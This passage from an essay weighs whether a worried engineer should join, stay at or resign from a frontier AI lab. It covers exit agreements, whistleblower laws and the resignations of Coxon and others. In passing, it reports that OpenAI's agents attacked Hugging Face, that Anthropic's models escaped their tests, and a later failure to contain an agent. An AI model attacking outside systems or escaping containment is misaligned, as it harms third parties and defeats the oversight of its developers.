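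These agreements could also mislead applicants. Someone who asked former employees about OpenAI before May 2024 might have heard few complaints because many of them were not free to complain. OpenAI has ended the practice, but 80,000 Hours thinks a lab could still put pressure on people after they leave. The engineer should ask for every document she would have to sign on leaving, and find out whether the company could cancel vested shares or stop her from selling them. She should do this before she joins, when she will have more power to negotiate these terms.

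Keeping shares can weaken a critic's case too. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still held some in OpenAI. At Stanford he called the OpenAI shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked having it. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Governments and independent testers may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they have to judge.

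### What the law protects

US law gives limited protection to employees who warn the public about AI. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing their concerns.

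The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. It would also protect those who reasonably believe that their company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no other law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, and that it was still pending on 5 November.

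California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some lab employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer would probably be protected in a safety or security job at the lab, but not if she trained models.

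Federal rules may replace the state ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) think it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI and that the states may move faster.

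Even under a good law, employees can struggle to prove that they were fired in retaliation. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that other employees will decide for themselves why it happened. If the engineer ever raises a serious concern, she should keep a dated record of what she said and talk to a lawyer before talking to a journalist.

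### Protesting from inside or resigning

The online post *Do you work at an AI lab?* begged lab employees to quit at once. It argued that clever people could see through their leaders' promises of a world without disease, that they would easily find other work, and that the public would soon regard them as early heroes. The post included a short resignation letter.

Someone who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% disagreed, arguing that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care much less about the danger. Humanity might therefore have a better chance if worried employees stayed until many of them could together press their managers for a pause.

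This is a better argument than saying that someone else will do the work, because it gives the employee something to do. If a successful protest would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save 80 million expected lives. Another year of capabilities work causes 960 deaths, so staying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a protest by more than about one in 83,000. But a public resignation could also raise that chance, and it would avoid the 960 deaths. The employee therefore has to judge whether staying or resigning would help a protest more. If she stays for years, she may also come to share her managers' views before the time to protest comes.

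80,000 Hours thinks managers listen far more to criticism from a high performer, and advises employees to spend almost all their time doing their jobs well. A safety researcher who follows this advice does more good while she builds her influence, but someone who trains models on a capabilities team does more harm.

The writer of the post then suggested that employees strike to demand that the lab drop capabilities research in favour of alignment. The critic expected strikers to lose their jobs, but thought a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The writer replied that a lab would not dare fire several expensive researchers in front of the press, and that in two years it might be too late. Another reader liked the idea of a union but feared that it would put salaries ahead of survival.

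In autumn 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power they have when they act together. After the board fired Sam Altman, allegedly for being dishonest, employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. His return also suited anyone who wanted the company to keep growing. A threat to leave unless the lab slowed down would be much harder to organise, because slowing down would hurt the value of employees' own shares.

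Coxon thinks the labs already fear such a threat. He told the Stanford audience that the labs talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and avoid a "mass exodus". If he is right, employees can already change what a company says, and may be able to ask for more. In his resignation posts he urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. By November, though, he considered protest inside a company less effective than organising nationally.

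### What changed after people left or signed

In 2021, seven employees left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and founded Anthropic. Few resignations in the industry have had such large effects. One effect was to add another lab to the race, so someone who leaves in protest should be careful about what she builds next.

The safety staff who left OpenAI in spring 2024 did not get the computing power it had promised them, but outsiders, including 80,000 Hours, took their departures as a warning. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had a clearer result, because OpenAI dropped one practice soon after the press exposed it. The letter that followed in June probably strengthened the case for Grassley's bill, but Congress had still not passed it more than two years later.

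More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing, and in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The letter may have influenced the essay, which has a similar title, but is less likely to have caused the pauses. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped their tests, which gave both companies strong reasons to pause anyway. The employees' concern may still have made the decision easier.

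Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Within days, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon with starting a public debate but leaves open whether he caused OpenAI's delay or only prompted the company to announce one it had already planned. Anthropic had said before he left that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, so its position was already changing. Anthropic also went ahead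 with its own listing in November. OpenAI's wider pause in late September followed a new failure to contain an agent, and that failure explains the pause better than Coxon's posts do.

Coxon's clearest effect was on what a colleague said in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed, and both men may have chosen correctly, because Coxon's work helped build more powerful models and Hubinger's is meant to make them safe. Hubinger also showed that a senior employee can say alarming things in public without resigning first, though a junior one might not be able to.

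Coxon left Anthropic because he expected competition to force the company to compromise on safety, though he had not seen it do so. In November he told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, that he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Ten days later he told AFP that there was not enough time left for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. He thinks highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027, so if he did go back, he might have little more than a year to do the research.
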